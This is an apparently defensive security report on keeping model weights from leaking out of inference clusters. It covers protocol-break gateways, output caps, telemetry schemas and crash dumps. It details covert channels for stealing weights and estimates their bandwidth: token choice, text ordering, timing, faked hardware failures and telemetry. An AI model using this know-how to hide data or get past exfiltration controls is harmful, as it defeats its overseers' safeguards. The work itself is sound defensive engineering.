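Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of the easier problems that it had first got wrong and Opus, a stronger model, had got right, and 7 to 38 percent of the harder ones. But the researchers also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions, so it received no information from Opus.

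| Problems | Number | Solved after Haiku's own answers | Solved after Opus's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19% | 23% |
| Competition geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28% | 37% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 67% | 72% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36% | 38% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 11% | 7% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 8% |

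Most of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. Opus's ten bits added 9 percentage points at best, and on the AIME problems the results were worse with them. Opus was also given the correct solutions before it answered, which it wouldn't have in a real service. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains.

Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production and suggests falling back on ordinary compression whenever Haiku fails. The idea may still be useful for the most dangerous models, which could run under the tightest caps and advise weaker models that write the text. This would achieve little if all models above a certain level were equally dangerous to lose.

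### Low delay

Customers also want answers quickly. OpenAI sells two faster modes for GPT-6 Astra, Fast and Ultrafast. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* advises developers who need a quick first response to have the model write a short opening before it reasons further.

Lossless compression fits this demand fairly well. Greenblatt proposed sending about ten tokens at a time and combining the answers to perhaps 128 customers in one message, so that the labels add little to its size. At 50 tokens a second, each customer would wait 0.2 seconds for the next piece of text.

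Rewriting is slower because the long version has to be complete first. A 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds at the same speed, during which the customer sees nothing. The strong model could avoid the wait by writing only a brief answer, which a weak model outside could expand into full prose. A reader of Rinberg's post pointed out that this might also be cheaper, since the expensive model would generate fewer tokens. The customer would then read the weak model's explanation, including any mistakes it introduced.

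## Gateways that parse each response and write a new one

A 500-token answer fits in 1.1 kB of token numbers, but a server normally adds network headers, labels, identifiers and timestamps. Someone who controls the weight host can write anything into this metadata, and few customers would notice. The gateway discards the metadata and writes its own.

### The protocol break

In an ordinary service, routers carry the server's own packets to the customer. With a protocol break, the weight host's connection ends at the gateway, which parses each message against a strict grammar (an exact definition of every message it accepts). The gateway discards the original message, builds a new one from the permitted values, and sends it over a separate connection, so none of the host's own packets reach the outside.

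Defence and intelligence agencies have long used such gateways to connect secret networks to less secret ones. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a connection that arrives over TCP, in which both sides confirm receipt, and continues over UDP, which needs no reply.

A firewall checks the host's packets and forwards the originals of those it allows. Simple firewalls check only addresses and port numbers. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance for industrial control systems from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also describes deep packet inspection, which reads a packet's contents. A firewall that does this can still forward a message unchanged, including any part its rules don't cover.

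A content filter judges what a message means, whereas the gateway ignores meaning. Filters that search for forbidden words can miss stolen weights disguised as text, which need not contain any, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that word filtering alone won't stop a deliberate theft. A soup recipe and instructions for a poison are both valid sequences of token numbers, so the gateway accepts either, and the operator still needs safety classifiers to catch the poison instructions.

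### The NIST control text

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures, deals with message formats in two controls. SC-7(17) consists of one instruction, "Enforce adherence to protocol formats." SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to test its defences at intervals it chooses. Its accompanying discussion lists possible techniques, including strict protocol formats and "disassembling and reassembling packet headers".

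NIST's catalogue doesn't require a protocol break. It lists deep packet inspection firewalls among the devices that enforce protocol formats, so an operator could meet SC-7(17) by checking messages without rewriting them. Taking headers apart and rebuilding them comes closer to a protocol break, but NIST offers it only as one option.

Thiergart and colleagues apply SC-7(10) to Weight Enclaves and treat monitoring as an addition to a physical bandwidth limit, which still holds if the monitoring fails. The control's testing requirement is also useful for a gateway, since staff can send malformed messages from a test host and record what, if anything, comes out the other side.

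### One response, field by field

Suppose a customer asks the example cluster a question and sets a limit of 500 tokens. The gateway numbers the incoming request 4,127 and records the limit. The host's answer has to match that record.

| Part of the host's message | What the gateway checks | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Network headers | Nothing, because the connection ends here | New headers |
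| Request number | It belongs to an open request | The gateway's own identifier for that customer |
| Token numbers | Each is in the vocabulary, and the total is at most 500 | The same tokens |
| Finish code | It is one of four: finished, reached the limit, tool call, error | The same code |
| Anything else | Nothing | Nothing |

The gateway checks that each token number is in range because a token number takes 18 bits, which can express 262,144 values, but the vocabulary has only 200,000 entries. It rejects the other 62,144 values. It also rejects control tokens, such as the markers that separate turns in a conversation, because they don't belong in text sent to a customer.

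Errors need the same treatment. When a server fails, it normally sends a description of the problem, which can be long and contain almost anything. Here the host sends only the error code, and an outside machine supplies a standard error message.

If the gateway drops an unexpected field and forwards the rest, it should also raise an alarm. The operator wrote the software at both ends of this link, so an extra field means either a bug or an attack. If the gateway itself fails, traffic has to stop. The Australian Cyber Security Centre requires this of cross domain systems, because otherwise an attacker could open the connection by crashing the gateway.

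### What rewriting removes

The gateway copies only the values from each response into a new message, which removes several places where a sender could hide data. The sender can fill some header fields fairly freely, such as port numbers and the starting number of a TCP connection. It can also use the padding that brings a packet up to its minimum length, which normally means nothing. In JSON, the text format most AI services use, it can reorder fields, add spaces or write the same character in more than one way. The gateway reads all these JSON versions as the same result and writes that result in only one way.

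*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a related device designed for international agreements on AI. In this setting, inspectors suspect the operator of sending out the results of undeclared work. The device sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre, overwrites the free header fields, sets padding to zero and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

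The gateway replaces some fields with random numbers because fixed values would let outsiders predict and hijack connections. The inspectors and the operator both contribute to these numbers, since neither may control them. An operator guarding its own weights can let the gateway generate the numbers.

The device leaves each packet's content unchanged and records a fingerprint of it for later checks. A gateway with a protocol break also rewrites the content, which removes extra fields and formatting tricks before they leave.

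Cankaya and colleagues estimate that tracking each connection takes 200 bytes of memory. If the example cluster answers 40 requests a second and each answer takes ten seconds to write, 400 answers are open at once, and their records fill only 80 kB. The researchers' test program, written in Python, a slow language, handled 39 megabits (about 4.9 MB) a second, which is 60 times the cluster's text output.

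### What rewriting leaves

An intruder can still send data out through the choice of tokens, which is by far the largest channel. The gateway accepts any sequence of valid token numbers, including gibberish, so an intruder who replaced every answer with encoded weights would still have the full 44 kB a second that token numbers need. Customers would complain, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have to alter answers only slightly, and re-running a sample of responses limits how much data such changes can carry.

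Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the gateway could choose the tokens itself. The host would send scores for about 50 candidates, and the gateway would pick one and send its number back. They estimate that this adds microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. In the example cluster, the scores would use about 4 MB a second on the link from the hosts to the gateway, but the gateway would pass on only the chosen tokens. An intruder could still falsify the scores to leave the gateway only one plausible choice, so the idea helps only if someone also checks the scores.

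Timing carries much less data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that on a 100-gigabit link with packets released every 10 milliseconds, varying the number of packets could convey 19 bits per release. That is about 240 bytes a second, so sending 1 TB would take more than a century. Sending a fixed number of packets for each connection removes most of this capacity.

A host can convey more through the order in which it sends customers' text, because it serves many customers and can choose whose text goes first. Suppose each packet holds pieces of text for 50 customers and the cluster sends 40 packets a second. The 50 pieces can be in any of about 2²¹⁴ orders, so the order alone could convey about 27 bytes a packet, or roughly 1 kB a second. A gateway that sorts the pieces by request number closes this channel with almost no overhead.

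An intruder can also send information by faking hardware failures, since the point at which an answer breaks off conveys information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 real hardware failures a day. Faked failures hidden among these at the same rate, with 13 bits in each, would convey about 1,000 bits a day. The 80-accelerator example cluster would have one real failure every 26 days, so frequent broken answers would stand out.

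According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data among valid data, so a cross domain system that handles complex data can only reduce the bandwidth available for hidden data.

### The cost of wrapping each token

Many services stream their answers so that customers can read the beginning while the model writes the rest. Each piece arrives as a separate event with its own labels and identifiers. Cankaya and colleagues put the size of these labels and identifiers at about 200 bytes per event and note that an event often contains a single token.

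If the example cluster's hosts produced these events themselves, 20,000 events a second would take about 4 MB a second instead of 80 kB, and about 98 percent of that traffic would be packaging. The cap would have to rise to match, which would cut the time to send out 1 TB from 145 days to 3.

Putting several tokens in each event helps, but customers wait longer for each piece. The table assumes that each customer's answer grows by 50 tokens a second.

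| Tokens in each event | Time between events | Output of the cluster | Time to send 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 4.1 MB a second | 2.8 days |
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 480 kB a second | 24 days |
| 50 | 1 second | 160 kB a second | 72 days |
| 500 (the whole answer) | 10 seconds | 88 kB a second | 132 days |

It is better to create the packaging outside the boundary. For every ten tokens, the host sends a four-byte request number, one byte for the count and finish code, and 23 bytes of token numbers. The gateway checks these 28 bytes and passes on a message of the same size. An ordinary web server further out turns each message into ten 200-byte events, using a template for the labels.

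The customer still receives a normal stream, and the cluster still generates 4 MB a second of internet traffic. But only 56 kB a second crosses the boundary, so sending out 1 TB takes 207 days. An intruder on the weight host cannot influence the packaging.

Network headers can undo part of this saving. A small packet typically has about 66 bytes of headers, more than twice the size of the message. If each of the 2,000 messages a second had its own packet, the headers would add 132 kB a second. With 50 messages in each packet, they add less than 3 kB a second, and a packet still leaves every 25 milliseconds.

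### Closing the ordinary services

The gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. A normal server also contacts many other services, and each connection is another way for data to leave. *Filter Network Traffic* (2019), an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK defence catalogue, recommends a list of permitted traffic where an operator can define the expected types, rates or patterns of messages, and suggests a list of known harmful uses otherwise. A weight host suits the stricter approach because its legitimate output has one form, so the operator can block all traffic at the boundary except the link to the gateway.

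The host's software will stop working until the operator has replaced the services it expects.

| Service | Why hosts use it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | To find the addresses of other machines | A fixed list of addresses on each host |
| Time | To keep clocks aligned | A time server inside, fed by a satellite receiver |
| Package downloads | To install and update software | Complete, signed software images that the operator sends in |
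| Certificate checks | To ask whether another machine's certificate is still valid | The operator's own certificates, which expire within days |
| Licence checks | To prove that the software is paid for | A licence server inside |

Name lookup needs the most care because it can work even on machines with no direct internet access. The host sends a query to a local server, which forwards it to servers elsewhere, and the host chooses the text of the name in the query. Names can have up to 253 characters, so about 320 lookups a second would use as much bandwidth as the cluster's whole output budget. A proxy wouldn't help if it forwarded the same names. Ten hosts that talk only to each other and to a gateway need very few addresses, so the operator can write them into a file instead.

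A one-way link works well for supplying the time, since a satellite receiver only receives signals. Software updates can also be sent one way, into the hosts, but the operator has to build, test and sign a new image for each one. Urgent security fixes may therefore reach the weight hosts later than they would reach an ordinary server. The delay matters less than usual because outsiders can't contact these hosts directly, though customers' prompts still reach them.

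### Attacks on the gateway

A gateway has to read messages from a machine that an attacker may control, and programs that read complicated messages often have flaws. Inference software had several in 2025. In April, the vLLM project disclosed that its connection to Mooncake, Moonshot AI's cache system, read messages in a Python format that can run commands when unpacked. Anyone who could reach the connection's network port could take over the host. In November, the security company Oligo reported that the same unsafe pattern had spread through copied code to inference servers from several companies, including Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft. That month, vLLM also fixed a flaw that let customers corrupt the server's memory by submitting a prompt as a malformed block of numbers.

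The gateway therefore shouldn't reuse the inference server's code. Its message format should allow only numbers, so that messages can't contain commands. If the format has only a handful of fixed-length fields, the parser can be a few hundred lines long and written in a memory-safe language. A parser that small can also be formally proven to accept exactly the messages in the grammar.

The NCSC's guidance for industrial systems doesn't count a one-way link followed by a software parser as a cross domain system, because the parser may have flaws. Under the guidance, hardware should verify the structure of untrusted content before software parses it. The guidance treats the outside network as the untrusted side, but a gateway in front of a weight host also has to treat the inside as untrusted. Hardware can check the small response format with only a counter and a few comparisons, but checking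 free-form JSON in hardware would be much harder. RAND's design for secure inference data centres similarly combines one-way links with formally verified rules.

Operators can also split the gateway in two. *Secure Delivery of a Payload*, by Nexor, which sells such equipment, describes a "catcher" that receives a message and a "thrower" that sends its content on. Attackers may break into the catcher and use it to attack the thrower, so a one-way link between them is useful where data flows in only one direction. Operators can put answers and prompts on separate paths so that each path can use a one-way link.

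A successful attack on the gateway wouldn't expose the weights directly, because the gateway has no copy of them. It would expose customers' conversations and let the attacker send messages in any format. The output cap therefore has to work even if the gateway is compromised.

If a thousand clusters used identical gateways, an attacker could exploit the same flaw in all of them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends some variety in the software along the data path. An operator could put two parsers written by different teams in series and let a message through only if both accept it, though this adds cost and another point of failure.

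### New features and encrypted answers

AI companies change their services every few weeks, and a strict grammar blocks anything its designers did not foresee. The security team could become a bottleneck, or come under pressure to add a field that accepts any text, which would defeat the gateway's purpose.

Many new features don't need a new field in the response. When a model calls a tool or fills in a form for a customer, it writes the result as tokens, which an outside server can turn into the structure the customer's software expects. Citations need only a document number and a position, which the gateway can check against the length of the prompt. For each feature that sends out numbers the gateway can't predict, such as token probabilities, someone must decide how precise the numbers can be and how many can be sent.

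Nested data makes the checks harder. The NCSC gives the example of a base64 field, which encodes arbitrary data as ordinary characters. Checking only the field's length and characters reveals little about the data inside, so a thorough check requires decoding the field and examining its contents.

Compression with a shared weak model makes it harder to keep the parser small, because the receiving side has to run that model, a far larger program than the parser, before it can check the tokens. The operator can run the decompressor on a separate machine and put the gateway after it, so that a flaw in the decompressor doesn't let unchecked messages out.

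Encryption is the hardest problem. Some customers want confidential inference, in which only the accelerator can read their prompt and only they can read the answer. As with encrypted reasoning, the gateway can then check only the length. Cankaya and colleagues store the keys so that a trusted facility can decrypt and check the traffic later. This can reveal a theft but not stop it in progress, and a freely chosen encryption key can itself hide data. Alternatively, the customer's encryption could end at the gateway, if the gateway can prove to the customer which software it runs. The customer would then have to trust one more machine, although a small parser is easier to inspect than a complete inference server.

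## Logs, metrics and traces that must leave the weight-holding machines

The gateway restricts answers to a strict format, but operators also need to know whether the machines behind it are working. Servers normally report this through telemetry, which on an ordinary cluster can use more bandwidth than the text sent to customers. If all of it leaves the weight boundary, operators have to raise the output cap to fit it, and a thief could also use the added bandwidth to steal weights.

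### Three kinds of telemetry

Logs are lines of text that programs write when something happens, such as a login or a failed request. Metrics are numbers that a monitoring program collects at regular intervals. Each number it tracks, such as the temperature of one accelerator, is called a series, and each reading is called a sample. A trace records how long each step of a single request took, across all the programs that handled it.

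Four groups of staff use this data, and they need very different amounts of it.

| Who | What they want to know | Least data that answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability engineers | Whether the service is fast and the hardware healthy | Metrics, plus logs and traces when something breaks |
| Billing | How many tokens each customer used | A few counts per request |
| Security monitoring | Whether anyone has logged in or started an unexpected program | A short record of each event |
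| Abuse detection | What customers asked and what the model answered | The full text of both |

Abuse detection needs more than summaries. Guo and Tomlinson call logging queries and the model's responses a key first step towards detecting distillation, and add that security and audit rules often require such logs anyway.

### Volume for the example cluster

Suppose each of the ten hosts has 10,000 metric series, the monitoring program reads them every 15 seconds, and each sample takes 100 bytes. The metrics then add up to about 6,700 samples and 670 kB a second, more than eight times the cluster's text output. If the outbound cap allowed for both, a thief using the whole channel could send out the 1 TB of weights in 15 days instead of 145.

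The 100 bytes are roughly double what common tools need. Most of a sample is its name and labels, which state what the number measures and on which machine. These average around 200 bytes, according to VictoriaMetrics, which makes a metrics database. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, compresses a sample to about 50 bytes for sending. VictoriaMetrics estimated that 5 bytes would be enough if the sender gave each series a short number and sent only the changes in its value. It chose stronger compression instead, because sender and receiver would both have needed to keep a record of every series. A newer version of the Prometheus protocol replaces repeated text with references to a list. Grafana Labs' *How Prometheus Remote Write v2 can help cut network egress costs* (2026) reports that this change more than halved the company's network costs for internal telemetry.

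The estimate of 10,000 series per host is also on the high side. Grafana Labs lists 1,328 series for the usual program that monitors a machine and 2,229 for the one that monitors its containers (the isolated packages in which operators run software). NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* shows that its monitoring program reports 25 numbers per accelerator by default, or 200 for a host with eight. The inference program adds perhaps 400. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists 18 general histograms, which record how often a value fell into each of many ranges, and every range is a separate series. The total is about 4,200 per host. A company's own programs add more, so 10,000 is possible but not typical.

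Operators commonly collect metrics every 15 seconds, though many wait longer. NVIDIA's program collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to *DCGM Exporter*, and Grafana Labs collects them every 15 to 60 seconds.

| Series per host | Interval | Bytes per sample | Metrics traffic | Compared with the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 seconds | 200 | 1.3 MB a second | 17 times |
| 10,000 | 15 seconds | 100 | 670 kB a second | 8 times |
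| 4,200 | 15 seconds | 50 | 140 kB a second | 1.8 times |
| 4,200 | 60 seconds | 50 | 35 kB a second | 0.4 times |
| 4,200 | 15 seconds | 5 | 14 kB a second | 0.2 times |

So the first estimate is several times too high for a cluster that runs only standard tools, but even those tools produce more metrics than text at their usual settings.

Traces and recorded prompts add to this. At 40 requests a second, with ten steps per request and a 500-byte record per step, traces take 200 kB a second. Keeping one trace in a hundred cuts that to 2 kB a second. Prompts are much longer than answers, so logging them takes far more bandwidth than sending the answers. At 20 requests a second, with 10,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, logging all the text takes 880 kB a second, eleven times the output budget. The ratio is higher for coding agents. The median agent request mentioned earlier, with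 195,000 tokens in and 317 out, would add 780 kB to the log for an answer of 1.3 kB.

Ordinary logs are the hardest part to predict, since their volume depends on what goes wrong. Some of ClickHouse's database servers write 4,000 lines a second under heavy load. At an assumed 200 bytes a line, one such machine would produce ten times as much text as the example cluster. OpenAI processes more than 9 petabytes of logs a day, according to *How OpenAI Reduced Fluent Bit CPU Usage by 50%*, a November 2025 case study from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software. That is over 200 times the size of the 10 trillion tokens a day that Altman mentioned a month later, which come to about 40 TB of text. But the logs come from all of OpenAI's computers, most of which hold no weights. The chatbot company Character.AI, which has thousands of accelerators, generates over 450 petabytes of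 logs a month, according to ClickHouse's *Scaling observability at Character.AI* (2025).

### Why telemetry breaks caps

A security team that imposes a strict cap on outbound data will probably get its first request for an exception from the monitoring team, whose traffic is large and hard to describe in advance. Any developer can add a log line that contains arbitrary text, or a metric label that multiplies the number of time series. Grafana Labs advises operators to watch for sudden growth in series from misconfigured programs or new software releases. Because nobody has written a grammar for this traffic, a gateway can't check it against one.

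Telemetry traffic also peaks when systems are under strain. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o, its log volume rose by half overnight and overloaded the logging cluster, according to ClickHouse, whose database stores the logs. During an outage engineers want more data than usual, so a cap that was high enough the day before now delays the repair. Blocking telemetry can even create more of it. Hunterbrook cites a bug report that Claude Code wrote 1.2 million error lines in roughly 80 minutes while repeatedly trying to send telemetry to an outside company's server. That happened on a customer's computer, but a program behind a strict cap could get stuck in the same loop.

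Each telemetry destination needs its own opening in the boundary, and a machine may send data to several. The CNCF case study describes several telemetry programs on every machine at OpenAI, including one from the monitoring company Datadog, and some software that sent its logs to two different stores. Hardware suppliers also offer telemetry programs. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* documents one that collects data from a customer's accelerator machines, and it lists every item collected and the reason, which gives a security team something to review. The teams that choose the destinations are usually responsible for uptime and have little reason to think about protecting the weights.

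### Recording text and timings outside

Full text logging, the largest item at 880 kB a second, is also the easiest to remove. Prompts enter through the boundary and answers leave through the gateway, so a machine outside can record both with no extra egress. Billing can use the same record, plus the count of reasoning tokens that the hosts report.

A machine outside the weight-holding hosts can also measure the quantities in nine of vLLM's 18 general histograms, such as prompt length, time to first token and the gaps between tokens. The other nine, which include queue time and how long blocks stay in the KV cache, need measurements from the hosts. When a model reasons before it answers, the outside machine receives only the visible tokens and can't distinguish long reasoning from a slow accelerator.

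Abuse detection that relies on records kept outside the weight-holding machines cannot use the model's hidden reasoning. If a classifier reads the reasoning inside, staff must also work inside to check its verdicts. The outside record is also sensitive because it contains customers' conversations. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (a description of the company's cloud service for AI requests from its devices) warns that an ordinary load balancer may log thousands of user requests during a troubleshooting session. If the customer's encryption ends only at the accelerator, outside machines cannot record readable conversations.

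### Summaries and fixed schemas

A collector inside the boundary can receive every sample of the measurements that must come from the hosts and pass on summaries, such as the average temperature of the 80 accelerators. Averages hide single faults (if one accelerator loses half its speed, the cluster's average speed falls by only 0.6 percent), so the collector should also report the worst value and the machine it came from.

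A fixed schema saves more. It defines in advance which numbers a message contains, in what order and within what range. The message then needs no names or labels, because the receiver knows what each position means. Even without summaries, two bytes for each of the 42,000 series every 15 seconds come to 5.6 kB a second, against 140 kB for the compressed Prometheus format. The operator can choose a much shorter list for the hardware:

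| Reading for one accelerator | Values the gateway accepts | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 127 °C, in whole degrees | 7 |
| Utilisation | 0 to 100 percent, in whole percent | 7 |
| Power | 0 to 2,040 watts, in steps of 8 | 8 |
| Health | Pass, warning or failure | 2 |
| Latest error | One of 255 codes, or none | 8 |

These 32 bits for each of the 80 accelerators add up to 320 bytes every 15 seconds, or 21 bytes a second. Sending 1 TB that way would take about 1,500 years.

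NVIDIA's program already accepts only numeric values as metrics, rejects negative counts and skips binary fields, but it also lets operators attach text labels and adds an error message to each error code. An outside machine can supply the message instead, as with failed requests. Each log entry can likewise contain only a number for the kind of event, the host, the time and one or two numeric details. At 12 bytes an event, 4,000 events a second would need 48 kB a second, so during a burst the collector should send each kind of event's number once, with a count.

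A schema limits how much data a message can carry, but it doesn't ensure that the data is true. An intruder who controls a host can report any value the schema allows, so the operator should assume that every bit could carry stolen data. Independent measurements expose some false readings, as when the building's power meters show that a cluster reported as idle is drawing full power.

The schema gives engineers less flexibility. A new kind of failure has no code yet, so it appears outside as "unknown error" and someone has to investigate inside the boundary. Software updates also change which metrics are available. vLLM hides a deprecated metric in one minor version and removes it in the next, so engineers must review the schema whenever they upgrade the inference software.

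### A small allowance with its own cap

The remaining telemetry should have its own connection and cap. If it shared the customers' cap, a burst of errors could delay answers. If the operator allows telemetry 2 kB a second, or 2.5 percent of the text budget, the two channels together carry 82 kB a second, and stealing 1 TB at full speed would take 141 days instead of 145.

The telemetry allowance matters more against a thief who wants to stay hidden. Earlier estimates limited such a thief to a tenth of the text channel, or 8 kB a second, because customers read their answers. Few people look closely at telemetry, so it is safest to assume the thief can use all of it. The extra 2 kB a second raises the hidden rate to 10 kB a second and shortens the theft from four years to a little over three. If answers were compressed to 3.5 kB a second, the same allowance would be more than a third of all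 outgoing data.

A tight limit on outbound data also causes some of it to be lost. When the busiest machines at OpenAI slowed down their logging programs, the programs dropped logs. Prometheus discards metrics it hasn't sent after about two hours, according to Prometheus' *Remote write tuning*. The operator therefore has to send security events first, hardware health second and everything else last, and keep a full copy inside.

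### Storage and review inside the boundary

That copy fits on a single drive, since metrics at the full 670 kB a second take up 1.7 TB in 30 days. The store belongs behind the same cap as the hosts, for the same reason as a cache store. A one-way link from the hosts to the store would prevent an intruder from using a flaw in the database to reach the weights.

The harder part is giving people access to the logs. Engineers are used to searching all logs from their desks and seeing thousands of lines at a time. With a narrow boundary, they can either work in a controlled room on site or send in a query and receive an answer of limited length, which counts towards the telemetry allowance. At 2 kB a second, a limit of 20 kB per answer would allow one query every ten seconds if nothing else used the channel. That is enough for one careful investigator but far too little for a large team during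 an outage.

The operator also has to run a database without the supplier's hosted service. Anthropic chose ClickHouse as the telemetry database for a tightly controlled, air-gapped environment, meaning one with no outside network connection. According to ClickHouse, the responsible team had only three people until that January and worried about software that needs constant attention. Running the database is a real burden for a small company, though at least one frontier developer has already accepted it.

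### What confidential-computing designs let operators log

Designers of confidential computing systems have worked on the closely related problem of giving machine operators the telemetry they need without showing them customers' data.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute has no general-purpose logging. A node can send out only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance, given a fixed structure and audited, and several independent layers of review check them for user data. Apple publishes the software of every production version, so outside researchers can examine what a node can report. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced the release of the source code for the program that filters a node's logs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced that Apple was extending the service to NVIDIA accelerators in Google's data centres under the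 same core requirements, so the approach doesn't depend on Apple's own chips.

NVIDIA makes similar choices for companies that run another developer's secret model on their own machines. *Operations and Failure Handling* lists the signals that operators need, including hardware health, capacity, failures and whether a machine has received the key to decrypt the weights. It excludes prompts, responses, weights and keys, and logging and tracing of message contents are off by default. Security events have fixed fields, such as the workload's identity, a fingerprint of its software, the time, the decision on whether to release the key, and the reason for a failure. These all fit a strict schema if the failure reason is a code rather than free text.

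NVIDIA also splits control over telemetry. The model's developer decides which events the software emits, and the machines' operator decides whether to collect them. A company that runs its own model could do the same by letting its security team choose the events and its reliability engineers decide whether to collect them, so that neither could open a new telemetry channel alone.

The narrow-output design needs more than these restrictions on content. Apple's filter runs on the node and protects against accidental disclosure, and Apple relies on the node to refuse any code Apple hasn't signed. The narrow-output design assumes that an intruder already controls the host, so the gateway has to check the schema again and the cap has to limit the volume. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) comes closer to this design, because its protected program can communicate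 only through one predefined tunnel. The model's owner must also be able to audit the program and confirm that it doesn't log the weights or copy them out.

### Detecting intruders through a narrow channel

Exporting more telemetry makes an intruder easier to notice but also gives the intruder a wider channel for leaking data. Guo and Tomlinson call for extensive monitoring, including records of who uses which data and models and how programs communicate, because unusual patterns can reveal an attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, however, that the protected environments used in confidential computing disable breakpoints, traces and counters, which stops both attackers and defenders from observing the program.

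Weight hosts are easier to monitor than most servers because they run only a short list of signed programs. Any program not on the list should trigger an alarm, which fits in a few bytes. Apple kept this kind of detection in its narrow design. According to 9to5Mac, the published code for Apple's nodes includes SecurityMonitorLite, a tool that watches for newly started programs and logins. The alarm is too small to include the details of what happened, so an investigator still needs the full logs in the inner store.

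Hosts should send security events to that store at once, because an intruder who gains control can silence the host or invent harmless reports from then on. The records made during the break-in are the valuable ones, and they survive only if they have already left the machine. (Logs that support re-running responses need stronger protection against tampering, which a later section covers.)

Other machines can supply evidence that a compromised host can't alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key server that decrypts the weights, which can reveal decryptions that don't match a scheduled restart. Baseboard management controllers report temperature, power and fan speed separately from the main system, but their network also needs to end at the gateway so that it doesn't become a second way out.

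Security teams normally collect events from the whole company in one place, since a strange login on a weight host is more suspicious if someone stole that employee's password a day earlier. Exporting the hosts' logs to the company's system would reopen the outbound channel that the narrow interface is meant to close. The operator can instead copy the company's security events inside the boundary, since incoming traffic is unrestricted, and analyze them there alongside the hosts' full logs. Only alarms then need to leave. This requires a second analysis system and staff who can work on it inside the boundary, and it only helps if someone reads the alarms.

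## Crash dumps, memory snapshots and administrative access

An engineer can learn from a few bytes of telemetry that a program has crashed, but seldom why. To find the cause, engineers usually save the machine's memory to a file and study it, or log in and inspect the machine. On a server that holds model weights, that memory includes the weights, and a login normally comes with a connection fast enough to copy them out.

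A host with eight 192 GB accelerators has 1.5 TB of accelerator memory, and a full dump of it is as large as about 220 days of the example cluster's text. Each of the ten hosts holds only about 100 GB of weights, and much of the rest of the dump is KV cache. But a fault in a program that spans all ten hosts can produce ten dumps at once, which together contain the whole model.

### Which files contain weight values

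| File | What it holds | Weight values |
|---|---|---|
| Process core dump | Main memory of one program | Sometimes |
| Accelerator core dump, full | All accelerator memory the dump can reach | Yes |
| Accelerator core dump, stripped | Which operation failed, and where | At most the few in use at that moment |
| Checkpoint image | Everything a program needs to resume | Yes |
| Virtual machine snapshot | Main memory and disks, sometimes accelerator memory | Probably |
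| Profiler trace | Names, timings and sizes of operations | No |
| Allocation record | Size, address and origin of each block of memory | No |
| Support bundle | Logs, settings and possibly any of the above | Depends on the contents |

The *core(5)* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual defines a core dump as an image of a process's memory at the moment it ended. By default, the Linux kernel includes memory that the program filled and leaves out memory mapped from files. It never includes device memory, so an ordinary process dump does not contain what is on the accelerators. The dump can still contain weights, because serving programs often copy them into main memory before loading them onto the accelerators. Programmers can mark areas of memory for the kernel to skip, according to Debian's *core.5*, but any weight buffer they forget to mark can still end up in the dump.

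Many Linux systems pass dumps to systemd, which manages background services. By default, systemd compresses each dump and keeps it on the local disk, up to a limit of 32 GB, or about five days of the example cluster's text. Turning storage off does not by itself keep dumps off the disk, because systemd has to write a dump there before it can extract anything from it, according to Arch Linux's *coredump.conf(5)*. If the administrator also sets the processing limit to zero, only a log entry remains, as openSUSE documents.

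NVIDIA and AMD handle accelerator dumps differently. NVIDIA leaves them off, but once an engineer turns them on, they include every accessible memory region by default, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. Engineers can exclude the memory, or have the software log the error without writing a file. AMD ties its accelerator dumps to the system's ordinary limit on dump size. After a fault, AMD's software writes one file for the accelerators and the Linux kernel writes another for main memory. A limit of zero stops both, so an engineer who raises the limit to study an ordinary crash may unintentionally turn on accelerator dumps. AMD describes the accelerator file as the state of the chips and the work running on them. It doesn't rule out that the file includes the chips' memory, so an operator should treat the file as if it held weights.

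AMD's debugger can write a dump from a program that is still running. NVIDIA offers something similar for programs that hang, and vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how to use it without including the memory contents.

A checkpoint image saves a running program so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. (In training, "checkpoint" means a saved copy of the weights.) A serving program can't resume without its weights, so a self-contained image has to include them. A virtual machine snapshot does the same for a whole simulated computer. Whether it captures accelerator memory depends on how the operator attached the accelerators, but even without that memory, it may contain weights from the machine's disk or main memory.

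Profilers record how long each operation took, and allocation records show which code requested each block of memory. Neither contains weights, but both reveal the number and size of the model's layers. Traces can also be large. If an accelerator performs 5,000 operations per decode step and the profiler writes 200 bytes about each, a ten-second trace at 50 steps a second takes 500 MB. Traces from all 80 accelerators take 40 GB, nearly six days of the output budget. The engineer probably wants the 20 slowest operations, which fit in 4 kB.

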